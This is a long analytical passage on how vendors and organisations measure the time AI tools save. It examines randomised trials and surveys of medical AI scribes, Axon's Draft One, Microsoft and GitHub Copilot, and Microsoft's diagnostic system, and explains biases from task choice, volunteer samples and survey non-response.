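*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the UCLA trial, which Paul Lukac and colleagues ran with funding partly from UCLA's Department of Medicine. The trial randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to use DAX, Nabla or neither for two months from November 2024. Nabla reduced the time spent writing notes by 9.5% relative to the comparison group, with a confidence interval of 1.8% to 17.2%. DAX reduced it by 1.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. eMarketer's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reports the DAX reduction as five seconds per note.

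Majid Afshar and Mary Ryan Baumann describe the trial of Abridge at the University of Wisconsin's health system in their slides, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The university's hospitals and the US National Institutes of Health paid for the trial. The hospital bought its licences from Abridge, which contributed no funding. Among 66 clinicians, the software reduced time spent on notes by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day, according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. Afshar and Baumann got 20 minutes after removing a few extreme values that their data processing had created.

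| Product | Advertised saving | Saving in a randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| DAX | 5 minutes a visit | 5 seconds a note (could be zero) |
| Nabla | 40% less typing a visit | 23 seconds a note (9.5%) |
| Abridge | 30 minutes a day | 20 to 22 minutes a day |

The comparison is slightly unfair to DAX and Nabla, because the UCLA doctors used them in only about a third of their visits and the trial averaged over all of them. Assuming the software made no difference to the other visits, dividing the average saving by the share of visits in which doctors used it gives about 15 seconds per visit for DAX and 78 for Nabla. Even the most favourable end of DAX's margin of error comes to little more than a minute per visit. The UCLA figures also imply that a note took roughly four minutes to write, so a five-minute saving would be longer than the writing itself, unless Microsoft's respondents also counted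 work outside the note.

Relying on users' estimates probably explains part of the gap. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a before-and-after pilot in a single medical group, computer records showed that frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes. In a survey, most participants reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The two figures cover different hours and slightly different people, but the researchers also raised the possibility that the doctors had misjudged how much time they saved.

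A much larger, non-randomised study supports the lower numbers. Lisa Rotenstein and colleagues compared about 1,800 clinicians who adopted AI note-takers at five American institutions with 6,770 who didn't, using difference-in-differences (ReachMD, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions*, 2026). Documentation time fell by 16 minutes a day, or 10%, and work outside normal hours did not change significantly (Mass General Brigham, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*). Adopters who used the software in more than half their visits saved three times as much time as adopters overall. But they chose to use it that often, and the doctors who use it most are probably those it suits best, so a hospital that required everyone to use it as much shouldn't expect the same saving.

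Vendors have a better case on burnout. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload with either product, and clinicians in Wisconsin also reported less exhaustion. These results come from surveys of people who knew whether they had the tool, so disappointment among those without it could account for some of the difference. Even so, a hospital worried about doctors quitting may have good reason to pay for such a tool.

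Hospitals overstate results too. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* published an account of the Wisconsin trial that put the time saved at 30 minutes a day, about a third more than the trial's estimate. Nabla's announcement of the UCLA trial, *NEJM AI Trial Reports Efficiency Gains for Physicians* (2025), correctly reported the trial's 9.5% figure.

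### Axon's Draft One

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, sells Draft One, software that drafts police reports from camera audio. When Draft One launched, the company said trials at police agencies had saved officers roughly an hour of paperwork a day (Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024)). A year later, Axon (2025) wrote that agencies were "consistently reporting time savings" and that users gave feedback in a survey.

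Some police departments had their own figures. In Fort Collins, Colorado, reports took eight minutes to write with Draft One and 23 without it, according to KQED. That comparison has the same weakness as Stanford's. If officers used Draft One for shoplifting and wrote up serious assaults by hand, the Draft One reports would have taken less time even if the software saved none.

In a preregistered randomised trial with a New Hampshire police department, Ian Adams and colleagues at the University of South Carolina found that officers with Draft One wrote reports no faster than officers without it (*No Man’s Hand: Artificial Intelligence Does Not Improve Police Report Writing Speed*, 2024). The researchers knew of no earlier experiment that had tested the vendors' claims about time.

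One department's result might not hold elsewhere, but police in Anchorage, Alaska, later reached a similar conclusion after trying Draft One for three months, and decided not to keep it. EFF, a digital rights group critical of the product, reported that the deputy chief had hoped for significant time savings but "did not find that to be the case", because checking the drafts used up time that the software had saved. Anchorage's trial was an ordinary pilot, so it is weaker evidence than the New Hampshire result. It does suggest a likely explanation for both results, which is that officers notice how quickly the software produces text but then have to spend time reading and correcting it.

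Adams and colleagues have since studied the quality of the reports. According to the ACLU of Oregon, they asked 92 senior officers to rate 80 reports, 20 of them drafted by Draft One, and the officers could not tell which those were. A department might still buy Draft One to get better reports, but Axon promised at launch that it would save time.

### A randomised trial by the vendor

Dillon and colleagues' study shows that a vendor can run a good trial of its own product. Most of the researchers work for Microsoft, its marketing team recruited the 66 firms, and all the data came from its software. Each firm agreed to hand out at least 50 Copilot licences by lottery. Half of the 7,137 workers received one, and Microsoft's usage logs covered both groups for several months before and about six months after. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which in a randomised trial mainly reduces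 noise.

Workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than workers without one. This average includes licence holders who rarely used Copilot. For those who used it in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimated a saving of 3.6 hours a week by assuming that the whole effect came from regular use. The two figures imply that having a licence turned about 36% of workers into regular users (1.3 / 0.36 ≈ 3.6). If occasional users also saved time, the 3.6-hour estimate is too high.

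The researchers found no significant change in the number of documents completed or in the time spent in meetings, even though workers used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else.

A saving of 1.3 hours a week is about 15 minutes per working day, compared with 26 in the British government's survey. Both figures could be right, because the survey covered every kind of task and the logs record only time in particular programs. But the result from the logs depends heavily on the definition of time spent on email. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of 56 firms in the same experiment, counted the minutes people spent reading messages and found a saving of only 12 minutes a week per licence, or 31 for people who used Copilot.

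The later analysis counted whole sessions in Outlook, including replies, and a session ended only after the worker had gone 15 minutes without opening another email. Someone who opened two messages ten minutes apart was therefore counted as spending at least ten minutes on email, whatever they did in between. Copilot users bunched their email into fewer sessions, which removed some of those gaps from the count. That may help people concentrate, but part of the 1.3 hours was probably time when they were already doing something else.

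Logs also don't measure quality. Microsoft's researchers could not see what anyone wrote, so they could not tell whether the emails and documents got better or worse. Random assignment gave them a sound comparison, but only for the outcomes they chose to measure.

### Speed, fairness and outdated versions

Vendors can object that a randomised trial takes too long, keeps a useful tool from half the staff and ends up testing a version that no longer exists.

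The first complaint, that randomised trials take too long, is weak. UCLA's trial lasted two months, about as long as Nabla's pilot in Denver, and the registration entry reproduced by Syfrah shows that UCLA planned to finish it before rolling out the winning product across its hospitals. The journal article came out ten months after the trial ended, but UCLA could read its own data before then. Random assignment takes an afternoon. Collecting and checking the measurements takes much longer, but a pilot without randomisation also has to do this to produce useful results.

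The objection that it is unfair to withhold the tool from a comparison group applies only if there are enough licences for everyone. Microsoft was limiting firms to 300 licences at the time of its trial, so most employees would have gone without one anyway. DWP had 3,549 licences, and allocating them by lottery among the people who wanted one would have left no more of them without. The objection also assumes that the tool is useful, which is what the trial is meant to find out.

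Trial results can go out of date quickly. The UCLA results describe DAX as it was in late 2024, and Microsoft announced a successor, Dragon Copilot, two months after the trial ended. A short trial may also end before users have learned to get the most from the software. Abridge says that at one customer the reduction in documentation time grew from 8% to 15% by day 150. But vendors' numbers go out of date just as fast. When Microsoft launched Dragon Copilot in March 2025, it promoted the product with the five-minute figure from a July 2024 survey of DAX users. If software changes every few months, the solution is to repeat short trials or keep one running as the versions change.

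A staggered rollout by lottery makes that easier, and everyone eventually gets the tool. In the letter-writing office, the manager could draw names to split the 40 case workers into three groups that start in April, May and June. The second and third groups serve as the comparison in April, and the third group does in May. The analysis has to adjust for the calendar month, because more people have the tool later on and a quiet June would otherwise look like an effect of the tool.

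The Wisconsin trial randomly assigned 66 clinicians to groups of 22, 21 and 23, which started using Abridge's note-taking software at different times over 24 weeks. Afshar and Baumann point out that Abridge could change the software at any time without telling them, so the version in week 15 might differ from the one in week 2. They checked the clinicians' daily figures over rolling two-week periods for sudden shifts. An update could change the size of the effect, but a busy flu season would not be mistaken for an effect of the software, because clinicians with and without it were working in the same weeks.

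In a staggered rollout, people who are waiting may borrow a colleague's access or save up the tasks they want to do with the tool, which can distort the comparison. The comparison also ends when the last group starts, so a three-month rollout can't show whether a saving lasts a year. To find out, a manager has to keep some people waiting longer or draw lots again when the next version arrives.

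## Choosing the tasks

Assigning licences by lottery makes the people with a tool similar to those without it, but the tasks in the trial may still be unlike the rest of the job. If a vendor tests its tool only on the task it does best, a perfectly randomised trial will measure the benefit accurately for that task but overstate it for the job as a whole.

A tool's effect on a whole job, E, is a weighted average of its effects on the tasks that make up the job:

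E = sum over all tasks of (share of work × effect on that task)

In an invented example, a case worker spends 20% of the day on letters, 50% on phone calls and 30% on updating records. A drafting tool cuts the time spent on letters by 30% and doesn't change the time spent on calls. It adds 10% to the time spent on records, because staff have to copy text between two systems. Overall, the tool saves (0.2 × 30%) + (0.5 × 0%) − (0.3 × 10%) = 3% of the working day.

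Whoever chooses the tasks in a pilot also decides how much each task counts toward the result. A pilot limited to letters would give a result of 30%. Even if its measurements were flawless, leaving out calls and records would raise the weight of letters from 20% to 100%.

### How the choice changes the average

The diaries from the Department for Business and Trade provide real figures for this calculation. The averages below weight the department's savings per task by how often staff recorded each task. These savings already count unused outputs and extra tasks as losses.

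| Tasks included | Recorded uses | Average hours saved per use |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, research summaries and meeting notes | 392 | 0.89 |
| All recorded tasks | 1,411 | 0.43 |
| Writing emails, summarising emails and simple questions | 441 | 0.23 |
| Presentations, images and scheduling | 114 | −0.17 |

A pilot of only drafting, research summaries and meeting notes would have shown Copilot saving about 0.9 hours per use, twice the average for all the tasks staff tried. A competitor of Microsoft could have tested only presentations, images and scheduling, and reported that Copilot wasted ten minutes per use.

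People probably soon stop using a tool for jobs it does badly, as a vendor might point out, but this makes little difference here. If staff had never used Copilot for images or scheduling, the average time saved would have risen only from 0.43 to 0.46 hours. Emails and simple questions lower the average much more because, although Copilot helped with them, they are usually short jobs with little time to save.

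Even the average of 0.4 hours covers only the tasks on which people chose to use Copilot. The diaries' total saving of about 24 minutes a day is 5–6% of a 37-hour week. Copilot presumably had little effect on work done without it, and a buyer who pays for a licence per person has to count that work too.

### GitHub's JavaScript experiment

One of the best-known figures for AI's effect on programming comes from a single task. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant separate from the office assistant. GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, sells the product. The trial ran in May and June 2022, just before Copilot's general release. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub and the fourth for MIT, so this was largely the vendor's own study.

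The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes for those without it. These averages leave out people who didn't finish. Slightly more people failed to finish without Copilot, so the real gap may have been larger.

The task suited Copilot very well. The instructions described a "toy" server that only had to read a piece of text and return another, without handling network traffic. Programmers began with skeleton code and a written list of requirements, and they could see the 12 automatic tests their program had to pass. Copilot suggested code based on the surrounding text, so a file that opened with the requirements in plain English was close to an ideal prompt. Simple web servers are also a common programming exercise, so the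 training data for Copilot's model probably included many of them.

The freelancers didn't have to understand a large existing program or agree on a design with colleagues. Their pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The 12 tests were the only check on the quality of their code.

Peng and colleagues had a reasonable defence for using one standard task, since it lets researchers time everyone on identical work. They wrote that the benefits might vary between tasks and that they had not examined code quality. But a study of one task answers only a narrow question, and even then the margin of error ran from 21% to 89%.

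The trial also gives reason to doubt that users' productivity estimates came mainly from their experience of the tool. Programmers who had just used Copilot estimated on average that it raised productivity by 35%, which was too low. The comparison group gave the same average estimate, though it had only watched a one-minute video and had never used Copilot for the task.

The 55.8% figure soon appeared in broader arguments. Peng and colleagues noted that US computer and mathematical workers earned $464.8 billion in 2021, and that a gain of 55.8% across that workforce would noticeably affect economic growth. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), an economic analysis of Copilot, described the JavaScript task accurately but cited the result as evidence of a "dramatic impact on software development". Applying the figure to a whole profession treats building a toy server as representative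 of all its work. If a programmer spent a third of the week on self-contained new code and Copilot saved no time on the rest, the same result would imply a saving of about 19% of the week.

The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect than GitHub's. The largest peer-reviewed field experiment, run at three organisations by Cui and colleagues, found an effect about half as large, and inexperienced programmers gained the most. Google's trial on its own engineers used a more complex task and found a time saving of 21%. The gap from GitHub's figure was smaller at ANZ Bank, where programmers with Copilot finished tasks 42% faster in a six-week experiment summarised in *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025).

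These studies also differed from GitHub's in their participants, measures and versions of the software, so the choice of task can't explain the whole drop. None of the percentages describes current products, because GitHub Copilot in 2022 suggested code as people typed and now also includes agents that carry out longer tasks themselves.

### Tasks beyond a tool's reach

Researchers can also choose a task because they expect the tool to fail at it. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2023 experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants both kinds of task. When developing new product ideas, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality. The consultants also had to solve a business problem using figures and customer interviews,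 a task the researchers had chosen because it lay beyond the AI's abilities. Consultants with AI did significantly worse on it than those without.

A vendor could have run only the product-ideas half of this experiment and published an honest, very favorable result, and a critic could have run only the business problem and published an honest, unfavorable one. Even together, the two results don't show AI's overall effect on consulting, which depends on how much of a consultant's work resembles each task.

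Fitzpatrick and colleagues found a similar split at their employer, the Central Bank of Ireland, which designed, ran and wrote up a randomised trial with 143 staff. Some participants answered questions about insurers' financial reports. Those with a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o took 33 minutes, compared with 50 for those without it, and their answers scored 17% higher. Other participants analysed a large insurance dataset, either with a GPT-4o tool or with an Excel file containing pivot tables. The AI users scored 12% lower and were no faster. The graders didn't know who had used AI, although participants reported their own times.

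The choice of questions also affected the results within the document task. Staff with AI did well when the answer was in one section of the report, and poorly when a good answer required information from all over it. A vendor could therefore bias a test of document work by writing questions of the easier kind, even if the test included every type of document.

These failures are poor evidence of what AI can do now, because newer models are much better at working with figures and long documents than those of 2023 or 2024. A task chosen then to make AI fail may be easy for it today. A bank that refused to use AI for data analysis because of the GPT-4o result would be relying on an outdated test, as would a software firm that budgeted for a 55.8% saving. But new models don't improve equally at every kind of work, so the buyer has to test each new model on each kind.

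### Microsoft's diagnosis study

Microsoft has tested a medical AI system on both rare and ordinary cases, and the results show how much the choice of cases matters. The system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), directs a language model through a diagnosis step by step. According to The Decoder, the model plays a panel of doctors, including one who lists likely diseases, one who picks tests and one who argues against the favoured diagnosis. Microsoft built the system, designed the test and published the results.

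*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an early version of the study, turned 304 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. In each one, a doctor or AI system asks questions, orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. A separate language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the case file and provides the information that the doctor or AI system requests.

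King and Nori (2025) reported in Microsoft's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO solved up to 85% of the cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the 21 physicians were generalists, and the rules barred them from consulting textbooks, search engines or colleagues. The Stack also asked whether the system was "finding zebras, not recognising horses", meaning diagnosing rare conditions rather than common ones. The researchers had themselves listed the reliance on complex teaching cases as a limitation.

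The version that *Science* published in October 2026 responded to both complaints. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the journal cases, against 36% for physicians with textbooks and online references and 22% for physicians without them. It also reports results on more typical emergency cases that Microsoft added, where MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a dataset of American emergency visits.

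MAI-DxO's lead shrank from 47 percentage points on the journal cases to 33 on the emergency cases, which is still large. This partly rebuts the criticism that Microsoft had picked puzzles no generalist could be expected to solve. The 33-point lead is the better guide to a typical emergency shift, because emergency departments mostly see ordinary patients. If one patient in a hundred resembled a journal case, the weighted lead would be 33.1 points.

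MAI-DxO, the part that Microsoft built, helped much less on the new emergency cases than on the journal cases. It runs on other companies' models, which Microsoft also tested by themselves with a simple prompt. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the results. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 78.9% of the journal cases by itself, and MAI-DxO added about four percentage points while cutting the estimated cost by roughly $3,000 a case. The newer GPT-5.5 solved only 72% of them by itself but almost 87% with MAI-DxO. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO, which also hardly changed GPT-5's accuracy or cost.

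The journal cases would therefore mislead a hospital choosing between MAI-DxO and a plain model. If one patient in a hundred had a case like these, MAI-DxO's 15-point gain with GPT-5.5 would add only 0.15 points to overall accuracy. Microsoft's researchers replied that gains shrink as models approach the highest possible score. They may be right, since an emergency record won't always contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. The hospital would still have little reason to pay for MAI-DxO in its emergency department.

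Both sets of cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. Real patients forget symptoms, describe them badly or arrive unconscious, while the Gatekeeper answers from a written file. The comparison physicians worked alone, although specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as the journal's. EconoTimes notes that the simulation did not measure the quality of treatment or what happened to patients. A doctor who misses the exact diagnosis may still recognise that a patient needs to be admitted, but the accuracy score does not count this.

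An independent study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston found a smaller lead. They tested an OpenAI reasoning model partly on real emergency department cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. This supports the view that AI can beat physicians at diagnosing ordinary emergencies from records. The 12-point lead doesn't show that the 33-point lead was wrong, because the model, cases and scoring all differed from Microsoft's.

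### Drawing tasks from work logs

The best remedy is to pick the tasks at random from a record of past work. Most offices already have such a record in their case-management systems, help-desk tickets and calendars. The evaluator lists everything staff did over a few typical months, draws a random sample and commits to it in writing before the trial starts. Neither the vendor nor an enthusiastic manager can then drop a task after seeing how the tool performs on it.

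A simple random sample may contain too few of the rare tasks to show how the tool affects them. Suppose the letter-writing office's log lists 1,000 pieces of work: 700 routine letters, 250 record checks and 50 appeals. A random sample of 100 would include only about five appeals. The evaluator can instead draw 40 of each type and weight the results by each type's share of the log. If the tool saves six minutes on a letter and two on a record check but adds ten to an appeal, the average saving is (0.70 × 6) + (0.25 × 2) − (0.05 × 10) = 4.2 minutes per piece of work. Counting the three types equally would make the tool appear to waste time.

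Within each type, pilots should also randomly assign which tasks staff do with the tool. METR's trials did this with programming tasks, but the programmers supplied the list themselves and could leave out the tasks for which they most wanted AI. Drawing tasks from the project's own list of outstanding work would reveal such omissions, though programmers could still decline to take part.

Hospitals can sample patients as they arrive. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients receive their normal care and those who agree also talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will then compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The study will use arriving patients who consent instead of cases chosen by journal editors, although the sickest patients may be the least able to consent. Because MAI-DxO won't direct anyone's care, the study can't show whether its advice makes patients healthier.

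The evaluator should publish the result for every type of task, including those on which the tool had no effect or made things worse, along with each type's share of the work. A vendor can reasonably object to a drafting tool being judged by its effect on phone calls, and reporting the results separately addresses that objection. It also lets other buyers weight the results by their own mix of tasks. An office with the same tool but a workload of 40% letters, 20% record checks and 40% appeals would lose 1.2 minutes per piece of work, even though the first office saved 4.2.

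Logs rarely record a quick question to a colleague or the time someone spends thinking about a difficult case, and they can't include work that becomes possible only with the tool. An evaluator can capture some of the unrecorded work by asking randomly selected staff to note what they are doing at random moments in the weeks before the trial. New kinds of work have no earlier version to compare them with, so they need a separate test of whether anyone wanted the result.

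## Choosing the participants and sites

Even if an evaluator picks tasks at random, the people who test the tool may be unrepresentative. The final report includes only people whose organisation agreed to a pilot and who then volunteered, kept using the tool and answered the survey. At each step, those who benefit most from the tool are the most likely to remain.

In an invented organisation, the sample narrows like this:

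| Group | People | Average saving, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 10 |
| Volunteers | 200 | 15 |
| Volunteers still using the tool after three months | 120 | 22 |
| Continuing users who answer the survey | 60 | 28 |

The survey average would be 28 minutes, nearly three times the average for all staff, even if everyone who answered knew exactly how much time they had saved. Each step adds at most seven minutes, so an evaluator who checked only one step might think the bias was small.

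### Which organisations take part

The best evidence on this step comes from household energy use. Opower, an American company, worked with electricity utilities to mail customers reports that gave energy-saving tips and compared their electricity use with their neighbours'. By February 2013, 111 randomised trials of these reports had covered 8.6 million households at 58 utilities. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), Hunt Allcott, an economist at New York University with funding from the Sloan Foundation, tested how well the early trials predicted the later ones. His data included Opower's own estimates of the effect in every trial.

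He used data on 508,000 households at the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the next 101, adjusting for measured differences between those households and households elsewhere. The predicted energy saving was too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. Media reports credited the programme with savings of around 2%, so the error was a fifth to a third of the reported effect. In a national programme, the error would amount to electricity worth $560 million to $920 million.

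The early trials correctly measured the effect on their own households, but those households were unlike the ones that came later. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded to it more. Utilities also began with the households that used the most electricity, and the effect shrank as they expanded to everyone else. For-profit utilities tended to wait for other utilities' results, and then got smaller savings. None of this required anyone to cheat, and Allcott points out that starting with the most responsive customers is a sensible use of a limited budget.

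Allcott gives a medical example with worse consequences. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation on hardened neck arteries, and only hospitals and surgeons with experience and low death rates could take part. The trials found the operation relatively effective, and its use nearly doubled. Other researchers then found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials, where some patients might have done better on drugs.

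The organisations in AI pilots are selected too. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the 66 firms in its randomised trial of Copilot. Each of the twelve bodies in the British government's trial had to commit to at least 1,000 licences, according to the Government Digital Service. Organisations that can commit to that many licences probably have better technical support than most, and perhaps tidier files, which would help an assistant that searches documents. The bias can also go the other way, because an organisation that likes new technology may already have automated its easiest work, leaving less time for an AI tool to save.

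Buyers should still consider trials from other sites. Allcott found that randomised results from elsewhere predicted a utility's own savings better than a non-randomised estimate from its own customers. A small hospital reading about a randomised trial at a famous one should expect a somewhat different, probably smaller, effect, and should run a short randomised trial of its own if the purchase is large.

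### Who volunteers

Australia's government tried Microsoft 365 Copilot in more than 50 agencies from January to June 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency, which coordinates government technology, evaluated the trial with the consultancy Nous Group, while Microsoft provided training and support. Participants volunteered or their agencies chose them. In the survey before the trial, 73% of respondents were optimistic about Copilot and 66% were already familiar with generative AI.

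The survey also underrepresented service-delivery staff, who make up around 25% of the Australian public service but sent in only about 5% of the responses. Managers, technology staff and policy officials were overrepresented. The DTA had encouraged agencies to spread licences across grades and jobs, but it acknowledged that self-nomination had biased the sample.

Analysts can correct for job mix by weighting the answers. If service-delivery staff saved 10 minutes a day and everyone else saved 30, the survey average would be 29 minutes, while the average for the whole workforce would be 25. Enthusiasm is harder to correct for, because evaluators would need to know how optimistic the people outside the trial were. They could find out by asking all staff a few questions before the licences are handed out.

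The DTA considered the 831 responses to its last survey enough to keep the margin of error within 5%. But a margin of error accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, so surveying ten times as many enthusiasts would shrink the margin without reducing the bias.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK* reports that the Department for Business and Trade gave about 70% of its licences to volunteers and assigned the rest at random. The department could therefore compare the savings of volunteers with those of randomly chosen colleagues. The difference would be an estimate of the bias in a volunteers-only pilot.

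### A hundred teachers in Northern Ireland

Some of the largest reported savings come from a six-month pilot in which 100 teachers in Northern Ireland used Gemini, Google's AI assistant. According to Google's *How AI is giving Northern Ireland teachers time back*, the teachers reported saving an average of 10 hours a week. By comparison, the 26 minutes a day that British civil servants reported saving comes to a little over two hours a week.

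Google supplied the technology and wrote this account. Its partner was C2k, the programme that provides technology to schools for Northern Ireland's Education Authority. Ulster University's *Empowering Educators with AI* (2025) lists a conference talk in which C2k's interim head, Damian Harvey, was due to present C2k's own method for measuring the effects of Gemini and Copilot in schools. C2k, the customer, therefore seems to have been involved in the measurement.

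The 10 hours are the teachers' own estimates. Google did not explain how the 100 teachers were chosen, what they were asked or how many answered, and it mentioned no comparison group. Of the three teachers whose work Google described, two were in charge of technology at their schools. Heads of technology are the sort of people who join an AI pilot, and they probably get more out of Gemini than colleagues who avoid computers, though these two may simply have been the best people to interview.

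C2k plans to train more teachers, and the Department of Education NI has announced a wider programme of AI tools and training. If the original 100 teachers were enthusiasts, the next few thousand will probably save less time.

These pilots often rely on keen users. Education Scotland's *Google Gemini Pilot Report, February 2025* (2025) describes a six-month trial in two council areas, run in collaboration with Google and others. The team worked closely with 30 volunteer "champions", who agreed to monthly discussions. Champions are useful for spreading good ideas and finding faults, but they are a poor sample for estimating average results.

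Google also publishes instructions for schools that want to run their own trial. *Gemini Pilot* (2025) supplies sample surveys, success criteria and a research question, "How much time do educators save on average per week", which presupposes that they save some. But Google also tells schools to have teachers with and without Gemini track the time they spend on particular tasks, for example over four to eight weeks, and to compare the two groups. A school that followed this advice would have stronger evidence than Google published from Northern Ireland.

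### Who keeps using the tool

Some people who get a licence stop using it. In the British government's trial, about 80% of licence holders used theirs at least once in a given 30-day period. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* show that only one in three participants used Copilot daily, although 86% wanted to keep it, which costs users nothing when their employer pays.

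Suppose an office buys 100 licences. Sixty people keep using the tool and save 20 minutes a day, while the other 40 give up and save nothing. The average daily saving is 20 minutes per active user but 12 minutes per licence, and the second figure matters more because the office pays for every licence. During the pilot, managers may also move idle licences to keen colleagues. This is a good use of the money, but if the evaluator then surveys only current holders, the results will leave out the people who gave up and make the tool look more useful than it was. The evaluator should count everyone who ever received a licence.

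### Who answers the survey

The effect of missing answers follows from a formula:

overall mean = response rate × respondents' mean + (1 − response rate) × non-respondents' mean

About 36% of the licence holders in the British government's trial answered the survey, and they estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. Nobody knows the average for the other 64%. If they saved nothing, the mean across all licence holders was about nine minutes a day (0.36 × 26).

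Nine minutes is the lowest the average could be if the respondents were right about their own savings and Copilot slowed nobody down. The highest it could be is 48 minutes, which assumes that every non-respondent saved 60, the most any answer could count for. The survey answers alone can't narrow this range.

Usage data suggest that the true average was below 26 minutes. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, whereas around 20% of licence holders were inactive in a given month. Although these measures differ and the usage data covered only 14,500 people, respondents seem to have been heavier users. If the inactive 20% saved nothing, nearly all of them must have been non-respondents, making up about 30% of that group. If the other 70% of non-respondents saved as much as the respondents, the overall average falls to 21 minutes, and if they saved half as much, it falls to 15.

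The UK government and Microsoft both equated the trial's savings to giving each of 1,130 people a year back. If the savings were 15 minutes a day, that number would be about 650, and at the lower bound it would be about 400.

Non-response can also create a trend where there was none. The Australian surveys received 1,556 responses before participants used Copilot, 1,159 partway through and 831 at the end. The DTA attributed the decline to a shorter survey window and survey fatigue. For example, 100 people might all answer the first survey, with 60 liking the tool and 40 disliking it. If 50 of the supporters but only 15 of the critics answer the last survey, approval rises from 60% to 77% without anyone changing their mind.

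Comparing the same people over time avoids this mistake, and the DTA did so for some questions. But only 330 people completed both the first and last surveys, and they may differ from the other participants.

Evaluators often check whether respondents match everyone else in grade, age or department. The Department for Business and Trade did this for its diaries, which had a 32% response rate. The check is worth doing, but it can't show whether people of the same grade answered because they liked Copilot. A better remedy is to pick perhaps 200 non-respondents at random and telephone them until nearly all have answered. Their average can then replace the guess in the formula.

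### HMRC's lottery

Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports that HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, addressed the problem of volunteering by allocating 3,000 licences at random across its departmental roles in the third phase of its Copilot trial. After HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey, self-reported time savings were 2–3% of the working week, or about 60 minutes for someone full-time.

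One such adjustment is to group respondents by how much they use the tool and weight each group by its share of licence holders. Suppose 40% of licence holders are heavy users who save 100 minutes a week, 40% are light users who save 40 minutes, and 20% don't use the tool. If heavy users send in 70% of the survey answers, light users 25% and non-users 5%, the raw average is 80 minutes, but the weighted average is 56. The correction works only if the people who answered in each group are like those who didn't.

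HMRC's saving of an hour a week is less than half the 130 minutes implied by 26 minutes a day, and not far above the lower bound of about 46 minutes a week. Some of the gap may be because tax officials do different work from policy staff. Still, one would expect a much smaller saving after removing volunteers and adjusting for missing answers.

The lottery also reached people who were unlikely to volunteer, such as the 46% of non-users who cited concerns about security and data privacy. A department planning to give everyone a licence needs to know why some people won't use it.

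Choosing at random who got Copilot avoided the bias of studying only enthusiastic volunteers. But participants still reported their own time savings, and a randomly chosen person can misjudge these as badly as a volunteer. The people who weren't chosen could have served as a comparison group, but that would remove the reliance on estimates only if someone measured the work of both groups.

HMRC has since started a much larger rollout. *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025) reports plans for 32,000 licences in 2025 and 50,000 in 2026, after a pilot that led to a projected saving of two million hours a year. If the projection covers all 50,000 licences, each person would save 40 hours a year, or a little under an hour a week. That is a more cautious basis for a national rollout than 26 minutes a day, but it still depends on users' estimates.

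### Trials that lose the keenest users

Selection can also make a tool look worse than it is, if the people it helps most decline to take part. METR designed, paid for and wrote up its second experiment on programmers, which included ten people from its first trial and 47 new ones. As before, METR randomly chose which of their submitted tasks they could do with AI, so participants had to do about half of them without it. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become popular since the first trial, and more programmers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the lower pay contributed to the refusals but that higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

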